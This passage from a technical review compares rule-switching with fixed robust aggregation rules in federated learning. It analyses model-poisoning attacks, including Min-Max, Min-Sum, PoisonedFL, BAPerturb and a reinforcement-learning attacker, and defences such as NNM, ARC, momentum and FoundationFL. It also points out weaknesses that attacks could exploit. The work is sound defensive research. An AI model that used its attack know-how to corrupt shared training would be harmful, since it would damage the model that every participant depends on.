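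The published tests of switching found *A Little Is Enough* much less harmful. Every rule in MixTailor's comparison withstood it, and in the black-box study by Zhao, Xie and colleagues, fixed rules and random draws did about equally well. This may be because the formula gives a very small $z$ in both tests. MixTailor's test had two malicious clients out of 12, which gives $s = 5$, $\Phi(z) = 0.5$ and $z = 0$. At that value, the malicious clients send exactly the honest average and do no harm. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues don't state which $z$ they used, but the setting left the malicious clients almost no room to deviate from the honest average. The black-box study had at most about four malicious clients among the 40 in a round, for which $z$ is 0.07. With 11 malicious clients out of 25, as in one of the tests in *Fall of Empires*, $z$ would be 1.07.

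### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine*, the source of some of the tailored attacks in the black-box study, also contains two attacks that need no knowledge of the rule. Both start from the honest average and add a harmful vector, made as long as possible without leaving the honest spread. Min-Max requires that the malicious update be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

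$$\max_i \lVert g' - g_i \rVert \leq \max_{i,k} \lVert g_i - g_k \rVert$$

Min-Sum adds up the squared distances from the malicious update to all the honest ones, and keeps this total within the largest total for any honest update:

$$\sum_i \lVert g' - g_i \rVert^2 \leq \max_i \sum_k \lVert g_i - g_k \rVert^2$$

An attacker who can't see the honest updates can estimate their spread from the clients they control, as *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes.

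In the 12-client example, two honest updates have a squared distance of 100, and a malicious update has a squared distance of $(1+\varepsilon)^2 + 50$ from each honest one. Min-Max therefore allows $\varepsilon$ up to 6.1. For Min-Sum, the condition is $10\,[(1+\varepsilon)^2 + 50] \leq 900$, which allows $\varepsilon$ up to 5.3. Both values are in the range that defeats both Krum and the median. If the two rules are equally likely to be used, Min-Max moves the model by −3.4 on average and Min-Sum by −3.0, compared with −3.9 for the best value of $\varepsilon$. An attacker who knows neither rule can therefore do most of the damage possible for one who knows the pool and the odds.

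As before, the example assumes that the attacker knows the honest mean exactly. If the attacker instead uses the average of the ten noisy honest updates, Min-Max allows an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.0, still below the 2.4 at which Krum begins to reject the malicious update.

This success comes from a weakness the rules share. Any rule that evaluates updates by their distance from one another has to tolerate differences as large as those between honest clients, or it would discard honest updates too. An attack can stay within those differences, and it has more room to do so when clients' data are heterogeneous.

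### Keeping the same direction across rounds

Drawing the rule at random interrupts an attack by making some rounds harmless, but this helps less if the effects of the successful rounds accumulate. According to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, earlier attacks did less damage than they could because the malicious clients coordinated only within a round. The paper's attack, PoisonedFL, also keeps their updates consistent across rounds, and it needs no information about honest clients. Xie, Fang and Gong report that it broke eight defences.

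Suppose a malicious push of length 1 gets through in half of 1,000 rounds. If the pushes all have the same direction, they add up to a length of 500. If each has a new random direction, they mostly cancel and leave a total of about $\sqrt{500}$, or 22. Switching to a resistant rule half the time therefore only halves the effect of a consistent attack, whereas randomizing the direction of the pushes would cut it by more than 95%.

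PoisonedFL was designed to work without knowing the defence, but its tests use one fixed rule at a time. For example, the paper's supplement motivates the attack with a case in which the server uses the trimmed mean on MNIST and there is one fake client for every five genuine ones.

### Damage across several rules

In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared seven attacks on 13 aggregation rules. Their own attack, BAPerturb, is based on the idea that every defence has a boundary, whether it accepts or rejects updates outright, as MultiKrum does, or reduces their weight gradually. The attacker uses the server's previous update as an estimate of the centre, picks a genuine-looking update near the estimated boundary, and flips the signs of some coordinates. Over many rounds, these small changes shift the centre.

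The researchers trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 2,000 rounds, sampling a tenth of the 1,000 clients in each round. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the final model misclassified. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing.

| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | BAPerturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 83 | 90 | 76 | 46 |
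| Median | 74 | 11 | 75 | 84 |
| Trimmed mean | 73 | 72 | 73 | 90 |
| Bulyan | 64 | 85 | 83 | 90 |
| *Average of these four* | *74* | *65* | *77* | *77* |
| Geometric median | 71 | 84 | 65 | 90 |
| FLAME | 15 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| RoseAgg | 39 | 32 | 42 | 20 |
| Plain average | 68 | 52 | 90 | 90 |

The first four rules are the pool from the black-box study. If a server used them equally often and its error were the average of their errors, Min-Sum would leave it with an error of 77%. The trimmed mean alone never exceeds 73% under the three attacks that don't depend on the aggregation rule. Changing how often the server uses each rule can't help much when the same attack does severe damage under all of them.

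BAPerturb's average is less reliable because the attack has different versions for different kinds of boundary and for rules that treat coordinates separately. Its figures for MultiKrum and the median may therefore come from different versions, but if the rule were drawn at random, an attacker would have to commit to one version.

These results also call for caution because the paper gives only one figure for each pairing, with no range of error, and doesn't state what share of the clients was malicious. The median's 11% under Min-Max also looks odd beside its 75% under the very similar Min-Sum. On MNIST, the error stayed below 6% for all four pool rules under *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max and Min-Sum, which agrees with MixTailor's finding that *A Little Is Enough* was harmless there. BAPerturb raised the error on MNIST to 14% for MultiKrum, 38% for the median, 69% for the trimmed mean and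 72% for Bulyan.

In the same results, switching between FLAME and RoseAgg would lower the worst-case error. On CIFAR-10, FedPerturb, an attack that alters only a few chosen parameters, gave FLAME an error of 77% and RoseAgg 15%. Under another attack, ByzMean, the errors were 14% for FLAME and 44% for RoseAgg. A server that used FLAME in 32% of rounds and RoseAgg in the rest would have an error of about 34% under either attack, and no more under the other five. RoseAgg alone would reach 44%. However, none of the seven attacks targets the pair, and FLAME has already failed against a backdoor that Yang and colleagues tailored to it.

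### How strong these attacks are in practice

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that poisoning is a smaller threat than such figures suggest. They examined untargeted attacks under conditions closer to those of commercial systems. To control a quarter of the clients of Google's keyboard, which has roughly one billion installations, an attacker would need 250 million devices. With 1% of clients malicious, which they consider impractically high for systems of this size, attacks lowered the accuracy of robust rules by less than one percentage point in most settings. These attacks included new ones adjusted to get past the rule in use.

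*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) repeats this conclusion as a reason to study adversarial examples instead of poisoning, but adds no new poisoning tests. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from poisoning attacks run with realistic client sampling and differences between devices. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became unstable or lost their effect. The server used plain averaging, so the study doesn't compare robust rules.

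Chen and colleagues also question whether an attacker can see the honest updates in time. A malicious client that waited for the slowest honest client before computing its own update might miss the deadline. Sampling is a further obstacle. They calculate that if a server picks ten of 100 clients per round, an attacker would need to control at least 71 clients to have a 99% chance of getting four or more into a given round.

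These findings don't favour switching. If 1% of clients are malicious and every robust rule loses less than a point of accuracy, drawing a rule at random can recover almost nothing. If nearly half are malicious, a single attack can defeat most rules, leaving no good alternative to switch to. Switching can help only between these extremes, where an attack strong enough to defeat one rule still fails against another. Federations of a few dozen organisations are most likely to fall in this range, because a few dishonest members would make up a large share of the clients. But Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such federations, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

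### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the attacks above choose each round's updates without planning for later rounds. In *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, Li, Sun and Zheng (2022) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to do as much damage as possible over the whole of training. The attacker knows the aggregation rule, the learning rate, the share of clients sampled, and the number of clients and rounds. Whenever the server selects any of its clients, it sees the model they receive and how many of them were selected, but it never sees honest clients' data or updates.

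The attacker builds a simulator from this information while training is under way:

1. For the first 100 rounds, it sends no malicious updates. It subtracts successive models to estimate the average gradient, then adjusts random images until they would produce a gradient in the same direction. A small network, trained on images the attacker already has, removes noise from the results.
2. It simulates honest clients that draw their data from these reconstructed images, and a server that applies the known rule.
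3. It trains a policy in the simulator, with the increase in the model's loss as the reward. The policy sees only the last hidden layer of the model and the number of malicious clients selected.
4. From round 100, it attacks the real system with the latest policy, which it keeps improving until round 400.

The policy chooses up to three numbers instead of every coordinate of the malicious update. These set how many steps to train the model in the harmful direction, how far to scale the result, and how closely to stay to the honest direction. According to the appendix, simulating a round took about 0.05 seconds, while Li, Sun and Zheng assumed 72 seconds for a real one. At those speeds, the attacker can simulate tens of thousands of rounds before real training is half finished.

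With 100 clients on MNIST, 20 of them malicious, the learned attack soon cut accuracy under Krum to about 10%. Under a median rule that first shortened long updates, accuracy averaged around 50%. Two older attacks did much less damage, even though they had the advantage of seeing honest updates. In one run, the server happened to sample five malicious clients around round 200, and accuracy fell sharply under every attack. It recovered quickly under the older attacks but stayed low under the learned one. A strong effect required at least eight malicious clients.

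The geometric median also failed. FLTrust held up better on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. When the root dataset was representative, an attacker who could see it reduced accuracy to about 50%, but one who couldn't had little effect. When a single class was over-represented in the root dataset, the attack did serious though unstable damage even if the attacker couldn't see the data.

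Li, Sun and Zheng did not test an attacker who didn't know the aggregation rule. They leave that case to future work and suggest that a server might defend itself by changing the rule during training. However, their method would need little modification to attack a known pool of rules chosen with fixed odds. The simulated server already samples clients at random, so it could also pick a rule at random each round. The attack policy maximises expected total damage, so training it in this simulator would approximate a best response to the mixture of rules over many rounds, not just one. The extra randomness would slow learning, which was already unstable with a fixed rule. If the pool were secret, the attacker would first have to infer the rules and their odds from past models.

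In a small appendix experiment, Li, Sun and Zheng trained a 28-parameter model on artificial data. An attack policy that chose two numbers left accuracy at 88% under the clipped median and 100% under FLTrust. A policy that chose all 28 coordinates of the update reduced it to 68.9% under both, which they describe as the worst possible result in that environment. FLTrust had looked invulnerable only because the first attacker had too few choices. MixTailor's adaptive attacker was also restricted, to four values of a single number.

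### What happened to randomised image classifiers

The same problem arose earlier in research on adversarial examples. Several defences of image classifiers added randomness, for example by randomly resizing and padding each image before classifying it. A change that an attacker computed for one random draw often failed on the next.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, defeated these defences by averaging over the randomness. At each step, the attacker samples several random draws, computes for each how the picture should change, and follows the average:

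$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\ell(h_r(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\nabla_x\, \ell(h_r(x), y)\big]$$

Here $h_r$ is the classifier under random draw $r$, $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the loss. This attack reduced accuracy to zero against random resizing and padding. Its designers had tested that defence against an attack on a fixed set of random patterns, but the altered pictures worked only on those patterns. An attacker who prepares for only one rule from a pool of 64 makes the same mistake to a greater degree.

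Attacks that follow the average gradient can also fail. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag (2022) studied defences that choose one of several classifiers at random. In earlier tests, which used the averaging attack, these ensembles seemed clearly more robust than a single classifier trained to resist attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this attack can fail to find a harmful change even when one exists. When two classifiers' gradients point in different directions, a change based on their average may not fool either classifier.

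Their own attack takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be selected. It adjusts the picture to fool the current classifier and keeps the adjustment only if the ensemble's average accuracy falls. Under this attack, the randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than a single classifier trained with the standard method for resisting attacks, which showed that randomness had seemed to help because the earlier test was weak.

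The method also applies to aggregation rules. An attacker could start with the best attack on the rule that the server uses most, modify it to harm the next rule, and keep each change that increases the average damage. This needs only the rules' outputs, so the jumps in Krum's output don't matter. Rule-switching may not fail in the same way, since Krum and the median can require opposite choices of $\varepsilon$, and some conflicts between rules may be unavoidable. But an attack's failure to find an update that harms the whole pool is weak evidence that none exists.

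### Requirements for a fair test

Many tests still use attackers who don't respond to the defence at all. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) includes a version of *A Little Is Enough* in which malicious clients neither coordinate nor observe other updates. FUSE assumes a better-informed attacker, who knows the defence and its settings but not the server's trusted data. Its main set of attacks, however, consists of seven standard recipes. A fair test of rule-switching would need more than this:

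1. The attacker knows the pool and the odds, sees the honest updates, and commits to its own before the draw.
2. It searches for the greatest average damage over the pool, using several methods and varying whole vectors as well as their scale. The researchers report how the damage grows with the amount of searching, because a curve that is still rising means that the search stopped too soon.
3. As a check, the same search runs against each rule alone. If it can't match the known tailored attacks on Krum or the median, its failure against the mixture means little.
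4. The attacker plans over the whole of training. It may wait, keep a constant direction, or learn from past models.
5. The share of malicious clients ranges from realistic levels up to the limit that the rules can tolerate, with repeated runs at each level.
6. Every fixed rule faces an equally thorough attack, so that the comparison is between the mixture at its worst and the best fixed rule at its worst.

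MixTailor's adaptive test meets the first requirement but not the second, because its attacker tuned $\varepsilon$ to one rule at a time. The attacker in the black-box study compared attacks by their damage across the pool, but it had only four ready-made attacks to choose from. The meta-learning study by Li, Li and colleagues trained attackers over entire training runs, which meets much of the fourth requirement, but its server adjusted the settings of one combined defence instead of drawing from a pool of rules. None of the three studies measured how much accuracy a random mixture keeps against an attack optimised for that mixture.

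## Whether a better fixed rule does as well

The argument for switching is that an attacker who knows the rule can defeat it. The opposing view is that a server can use one good rule and publish it. The distance condition already provides a guarantee of this kind, because its constant $\kappa$ limits the rule's error whatever the malicious clients send, even if they know the rule. If $\kappa$ is small enough, secrecy and random selection add little protection.

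### Averaging neighbours before aggregating

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues lower $\kappa$ by adding a step in front of a standard rule. They call it nearest-neighbour mixing, or NNM. The server replaces every update $g_i$ with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, counting $g_i$ itself:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} g_{i:j}$$

where $g_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th nearest update to $g_i$. It then applies Krum, the median or another rule to the mixed vectors $y_1, \ldots, y_n$.

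In the earlier example, the five updates are 1, 4, 5, 6 and −66, with $f = 1$. The four updates nearest to each honest one, counting itself, are the four honest ones, so mixing changes each honest update to 4 and changes −66 to −14. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean then all return 4, the exact average of the honest updates. A subtler attacker who sends 0.9 has slightly more effect. The mixed values are then 2.7, 2.7, 4, 4 and 4, and the trimmed mean is 3.6, compared with 3.3 without mixing.

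The method works because at most $f$ of an honest update's $n-f$ neighbours can be malicious, and those must lie at least as close as the honest updates they displace. The mixed honest vectors therefore end up close to one another and to the honest average. If the original rule has constant $\kappa$, the combination has a constant of at most

$$\kappa' \leq \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

The median, the geometric median and Krum need mixing because their own constants don't shrink to zero as malicious clients become rarer. Suppose half of the honest clients send −1 and half send 1. A single malicious client who sends 1 makes all three rules return 1, although the honest average is 0. With mixing, the constant falls in proportion to $f/n$, the best possible order. The trimmed mean achieves that order without mixing, as long as the malicious share stays a fixed margin below one half.

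"Order" leaves out constant factors, and here they are large. The table compares the proved bounds on $\kappa$ with the floor for any rule.

| Malicious share | Median | NNM, then median | Trimmed mean | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 5.4 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 7.1 | 16.2 | 2.7 | 0.33 |

Above a malicious share of about 9%, mixing makes the proved bound for the median worse, but it improved the median's results in tests. Allouah and colleagues trained a model on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very heterogeneous data. They ran five attacks, including optimised versions of *A Little Is Enough* and the reversed average, and repeated each test with five random seeds. With no malicious clients, plain averaging reached 98% accuracy. The next table gives each rule's accuracy under the attack that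 lowered it most.

| Rule | Alone | After NNM |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

These are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so they overstate how well every method performs. All five attacks also predate NNM, so none was designed against it, and 79% isn't a true worst case.

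The full results allow a rough comparison with switching, if we assume that its accuracy is the average of its rules' accuracies, weighted by their odds. Without NNM, drawing the four rules with equal odds would give 41% under the worst attack. No choice of odds could beat the 58% that the geometric median got alone, because the other three rules did worse against the attack that hurt it most. With NNM in front of every rule, the best odds would use the trimmed mean 87% of the time and the geometric median otherwise. This would raise worst-case accuracy from 79.0% to 79.3%, a gain far smaller than the variation between seeds or the more than 20 points gained by adding NNM.

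The same experiments included bucketing, a defence that does rely on chance. It shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and passes the group averages to a robust rule. This makes the rule's inputs more alike on average, but not in every round, and Allouah and colleagues point out that the rounds where it fails are an attacker's best opportunity. When the server pairs up 17 clients, four malicious clients can also spoil four of the nine groups. Bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst-case accuracy from 58% to 40%.

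### A floor under every defence

Allouah and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any learning algorithm, using two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose $n-f$ clients have data that favour the model 0 and the other $f$ have data that favour some other model $z$. In the first situation, those $f$ clients are malicious but behave exactly as honest clients with unusual data would. In the second, they are honest, and $f$ of the others are malicious. The best model for the honest clients is 0 in the first case and $\frac{f}{n-f}z$ in the second. The server receives the same messages in both, so its answer must be wrong in at least one. The squared gradient at its final model is then at least

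$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2$$

where $G^2$ again limits how much the honest gradients differ.

This argument also applies when the server draws its rule at random. The server's output may vary, but its distribution is the same in both situations, so the bound still holds for the average error. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) states a version that averages over the algorithm's randomness. The attacker in the proof doesn't use the rule, the pool or the odds, so the bound holds even if the server hides them.

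The 2025 version also lets the differences between honest clients grow with the overall gradient, at a rate $B^2$. No algorithm can then give any guarantee once the malicious share reaches $1/(2+B^2)$. The limit is a third of the clients at $B^2 = 1$ and a fifth at $B^2 = 3$.

This floor is still far below what researchers can guarantee. With 20% malicious clients, the floor is $0.08\,G^2$, while the guarantee for the trimmed mean, $4\kappa G^2$, is $10.7\,G^2$, or 128 times as much. For the median after mixing, the ratio is nearly 800. A switching scheme could in principle do better than every rule in its pool without its error falling below the floor. But a fixed weighted average of the pool's results never has a larger average squared error than the random draw, so any improvement in $\kappa$ that a designer could prove for a mixture would also hold for that average, which is a fixed rule.

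The floor applies only to servers that have nothing but the clients' messages, so it doesn't cover FLTrust, which also has a root dataset. It also describes the worst possible learning problem from any starting point, so a defence can do better on an easier problem.

### Why a rule needs to remember its clients

The distance condition applies to each round separately, but small errors can accumulate over many rounds. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that a large class of rules can't prevent this, even when all honest clients draw on the same data. The class contains every algorithm whose output stays the same when the updates are shuffled among the clients separately in each round, including Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both medians.

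The proof again compares two cases. In the first, every client is honest. A client's gradient at the model $x$ is usually $\mu x$, but with a small probability it draws an unusual training example and sends a much lower number. These rare gradients are genuine, and they move the best model away from 0. In the second case, the best model is 0 and honest clients always send $\mu x$. The malicious clients imitate the rare gradients, sending as many in each round as chance would have produced. The server sees the same collection of numbers in both cases, so after $t$ rounds its expected excess loss in at least one of them is

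$$\mathbb{E}[F(x_t)] - F^* \geq \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of clients that are malicious, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest gradient and $\mu$ measures the curvature of the loss. $\Omega$ means the bound holds up to a constant factor. More rounds of training don't reduce the error.

Karimireddy and colleagues don't discuss random mixtures of rules, but their argument extends to them. If all of the server's random draws are fixed in advance, the server follows a known sequence of rules, and its output still doesn't depend on which client sent which update. The argument therefore applies to every such sequence, and so to the average over them. MixTailor has the same error floor as Krum, and keeping the pool and the odds secret doesn't change this, because the malicious clients send the same numbers whatever the server does. A selector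 such as FedStrategist records how each rule performed but not what each client sent, so its record doesn't help against this attack. Its validation data might help, since the theorem assumes that the server has none.

The theorem holds only when there are at least $4(1+\ln t)$ malicious clients, which means 32 for 1,000 rounds and 48 for 50,000. MixTailor's tests used two or four, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It is more relevant to large federations.

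Only a server that tracks clients can tell the two cases apart. Genuine rare gradients come from different clients each time, whereas the false ones keep coming from the same few. The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is momentum, the running average of gradients that clients also send under MDAM:

$$m_i^t = (1-\beta)\,g_i^t + \beta\, m_i^{t-1}$$

Independent noise mostly cancels in such an average, but a steady malicious push does not. At $\beta = 0.9$, the variance of the noise falls to $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ of its original value, or about 5%.

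In the example with 12 clients, suppose the honest mean stays constant for long enough that momentum's only effect is to reduce the noise, from 50 to about 2.6. Each coordinate of the honest mean is then 0.62 standard deviations from zero, instead of 0.14. Two malicious clients can still drag the median down by about 0.25 standard deviations, but that is no longer enough to reverse it. With the median, the model therefore moves forwards at roughly 60% of the normal speed or better, whatever $\varepsilon$ the attacker chooses. Krum now rejects the malicious update when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.84, down from about 7. But Krum can still move the model backwards, so a server that switched between the two rules with equal odds could also move it slightly backwards overall. With momentum, the median alone is the better choice in this example.

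With momentum and a suitable robust rule, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient shrinks roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

so that enough rounds $T$ make it as small as the operator likes. This holds only when honest clients' data come from the same source, since momentum can't average away lasting differences between clients. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally improved all five robust rules, and centered clipping did best under almost every attack. Their version of centered clipping also uses history, because it measures each update's length from the previous round's result.

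### Clipping to a moving limit

Yang and colleagues' attack on centered clipping showed how hard it is to choose one maximum length for every task. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues prove that clipping updates to a fixed maximum length before aggregating them violates the distance condition for every $\kappa$. If all honest clients send the same vector and it is longer than the maximum, the honest variance is zero, so the condition requires the server to return that vector exactly, but clipping has already shortened it.

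Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping or ARC, sets the limit afresh in each round:

1. The server ranks the updates by length.
2. It computes $k = \lfloor 2f(n-f)/n \rfloor$, which is never less than $f$.
3. It shortens the $k$ longest updates to the length of the next one in the ranking.
4. It passes the results to a robust rule, usually with NNM in between.

For the updates 1, 4, 5, 6 and −66, $k$ is 1, so −66 becomes −6. Because $k$ is at least $f$, at least one of the $k+1$ longest updates is honest, so no malicious update can stay longer than the longest honest one. Adding ARC raises the original rule's constant $\kappa$ by at most $2f/(n-2f)$, and so at most triples it.

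ARC can beat the general floor for heterogeneous data if the honest gradients are bounded at the starting model, which designers can often arrange. In tests on MNIST with 15 clients and high heterogeneity, a fixed limit of 2 was the best of four fixed limits when three clients were malicious, but its worst-case accuracy was below 50% when four were. ARC matched or beat the best fixed limit in every configuration of that test. It offers part of the promised benefit of rule-switching because it adapts to each round's updates, and the operator can publish how it works.

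### Adding copies of one client's update

FoundationFL, from *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, keeps the trimmed mean or the median but changes its input. The server builds two artificial vectors, one from the largest value in each coordinate and one from the smallest. It finds the update whose distance to the nearer of these two vectors is largest, and adds $n/2$ copies of that update to the $n$ original updates. It then applies the trimmed mean or the median to all $1.5n$ vectors.

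Fang and colleagues tested this with 20% malicious clients. The table gives error rates without an attack and under the worst of six untargeted attacks.

| Dataset | Trimmed mean, no attack | Trimmed mean, worst attack | FoundationFL, no attack | FoundationFL, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6% | 27% | 5% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21% | 47% | 18% | 20% |
| Purchase | 21% | 47% | 17% | 22% |
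| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 79% | 22% | 25% |

Purchase is a set of shopping records. FoundationFL here uses the trimmed mean, and the version with the median did about as well. On MNIST, the error stayed at or below 12% when 45% of clients were malicious. When half were malicious, it rose to 64% with the trimmed mean and 27% with the median.

The attackers in these tests had not studied the method. Two of the later attacks are labelled "adaptive", but both come from *A Little Is Enough*, which is older than FoundationFL and doesn't target the step that chooses which update to copy. If the results also held against attackers who had studied the method, there would be little reason to switch rules.

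That step is weak because an update can score higher than a central one by being extreme in different directions in different coordinates. Suppose there are two coordinates, honest values run from −1 to 1 in each, and the two artificial vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The central update (0, 0) lies 1.4 units from both, but (1, −1) lies 2 units from both and gets the higher score. An attack that pushes each parameter against its honest direction produces roughly this kind of update.

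With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, an attacker whose update was chosen would control 70 of the 150 vectors, including the 50 copies. The median would then lie between the fifth and sixth most extreme honest values, instead of between the 30th and 31st without the copies. Published results show that an attacker's update can sometimes be chosen. When Fang and colleagues updated the model with the chosen update alone, the error on MNIST reached 91% under the attack tailored to Krum. It was only 12% under the attack tailored to the trimmed mean, so that kind of malicious update either isn't always chosen or doesn't always do much harm. Nobody appears to have tested an attack designed both to be chosen and to do damage.

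The theory behind FoundationFL doesn't answer the question either. Its convergence proofs assume that the server makes the extra updates from its own clean data, whereas the actual method copies a client's update. FoundationFL keeps no record of its clients from round to round, so the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to it too.

### What switching costs

Robust rules lose some accuracy even when every client is honest, so a server that switches among them does too. When Fang and colleagues ran tests without an attack, the error on Fashion-MNIST was 18% for plain averaging, 21% for the trimmed mean and 23% for the median. Choosing at random between the two robust rules would probably give an error between 21% and 23%, while FoundationFL matched plain averaging.

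The loss is larger when some kinds of data are rare. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before, with 16 clients and no attacker. The median, the geometric median and Krum learned only the two most common digits and stopped at 75% accuracy, because they treated gradients from the rarer digits as outliers. The trimmed mean and centered clipping avoided this problem. It affected three of the four families of rules in MixTailor's pool, and choosing at random among rules that share a bias doesn't remove it.

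With a pool, the server also sometimes uses the weakest rules, which is why picking each rule with equal probability did so much worse than using the geometric median alone in the comparison of unmixed rules. Schroth and colleagues recommend choosing rules of similar robustness, which reduces this problem, but switching adds less when all the rules are better.

Computation matters less, because a server that can handle switching between Krum and Bulyan can usually handle NNM. NNM compares every pair of updates, as Krum does, and MixTailor already took more than twice as long per round as Krum. ARC only has to compute the updates' lengths and sort them. A pool of simpler rules, such as the trimmed mean and the median, would take less computation than either NNM or a pool of Krum and Bulyan.

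Secure aggregation is a harder obstacle because NNM, ARC and FoundationFL, like Krum, need the individual updates that it hides. The approximate geometric median of Pillutla and colleagues doesn't need them. Karimireddy and colleagues describe single-step centered clipping as compatible with secure aggregation, since it needs only the sum of the shortened differences. Each client could shorten its own difference, but the system would have to check that malicious clients had done so.

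Under secure aggregation, switching rules creates an additional problem that a fixed public rule avoids. Clients help compute the result, so they may learn which rule the server has drawn before the round ends. For example, the geometric median needs several passes of averaging, while centered clipping needs one. A malicious client that noticed a second pass could change what it sent, so the protocol would have to bind clients to their first answer.

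### How many malicious clients take part in a round

These comparisons matter most when many clients are malicious. When only 1% are, a share that Shejwalkar and colleagues already consider too high for very large systems, the proved constant for the trimmed mean is only 0.06, so mixing and switching both have little left to improve.

A robust rule needs an honest majority among the clients sampled in each round, not just in the whole population. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server samples ten clients per round, at least half of the sample will be malicious in 3.3% of rounds. With 30 clients per round, this happens about once in 4,300 rounds. If 1% of the population is malicious, samples of ten lose their honest majority only once in about 41 million rounds.

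In a round without an honest majority, the server can't tell from the updates which group to trust, and drawing a different rule doesn't help. Larger samples of clients make such rounds rarer, and capping the length of each step can contain the damage. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) credits an earlier method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, with handling some rounds in which malicious clients dominate.

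Sampling also weakens momentum, because a client that misses rounds may have an out-of-date running average. If a malicious client turns honest, its average still contains the malicious gradients it sent earlier. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that momentum needs a memory of about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds to reach its best guarantee, or over 200 rounds in a training run of 50,000. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their lower bound applies to all algorithms, with or without memory, if the malicious clients can be different ones in every round, as MixTailor's threat model allows.

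One way to shorten the memory is to have clients compute more accurate gradients within a single round, from larger batches of examples. Doing this in every round would take batches that grow in proportion to $T$, which is far too expensive. DynaBRO, the method that Dorfman and colleagues propose, does it only occasionally. In each round the server draws a number $J$, where $J = 1$ has probability 1/2, $J = 2$ has probability 1/4, and so on. Clients send gradients computed from batches of 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$ examples. The server applies a robust rule to each batch size separately and combines the results $R_0$, $R_{J-1}$ and $R_J$ as

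$$R_0 + 2^J\,(R_J - R_{J-1})$$

omitting the second term if $2^J$ exceeds $T$. The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability of drawing $J$, so the differences add up on average to the result for the largest batch. Each client processes only about $\log T$ examples per round on average. A filter guards against clients that change sides in the middle of a round.

DynaBRO nearly matches the best known rate for a fixed set of malicious clients as long as the set changes in no more than about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds. Beyond that, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of changes. The analysis assumes that all clients draw on the same data and that the noise in their gradients never exceeds a fixed limit. Like MixTailor, DynaBRO makes a random draw every round, but the clients must know the result before they start work. The draw keeps the computation needed for accurate gradients manageable,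 and the guarantee doesn't depend on hiding it from the attacker.
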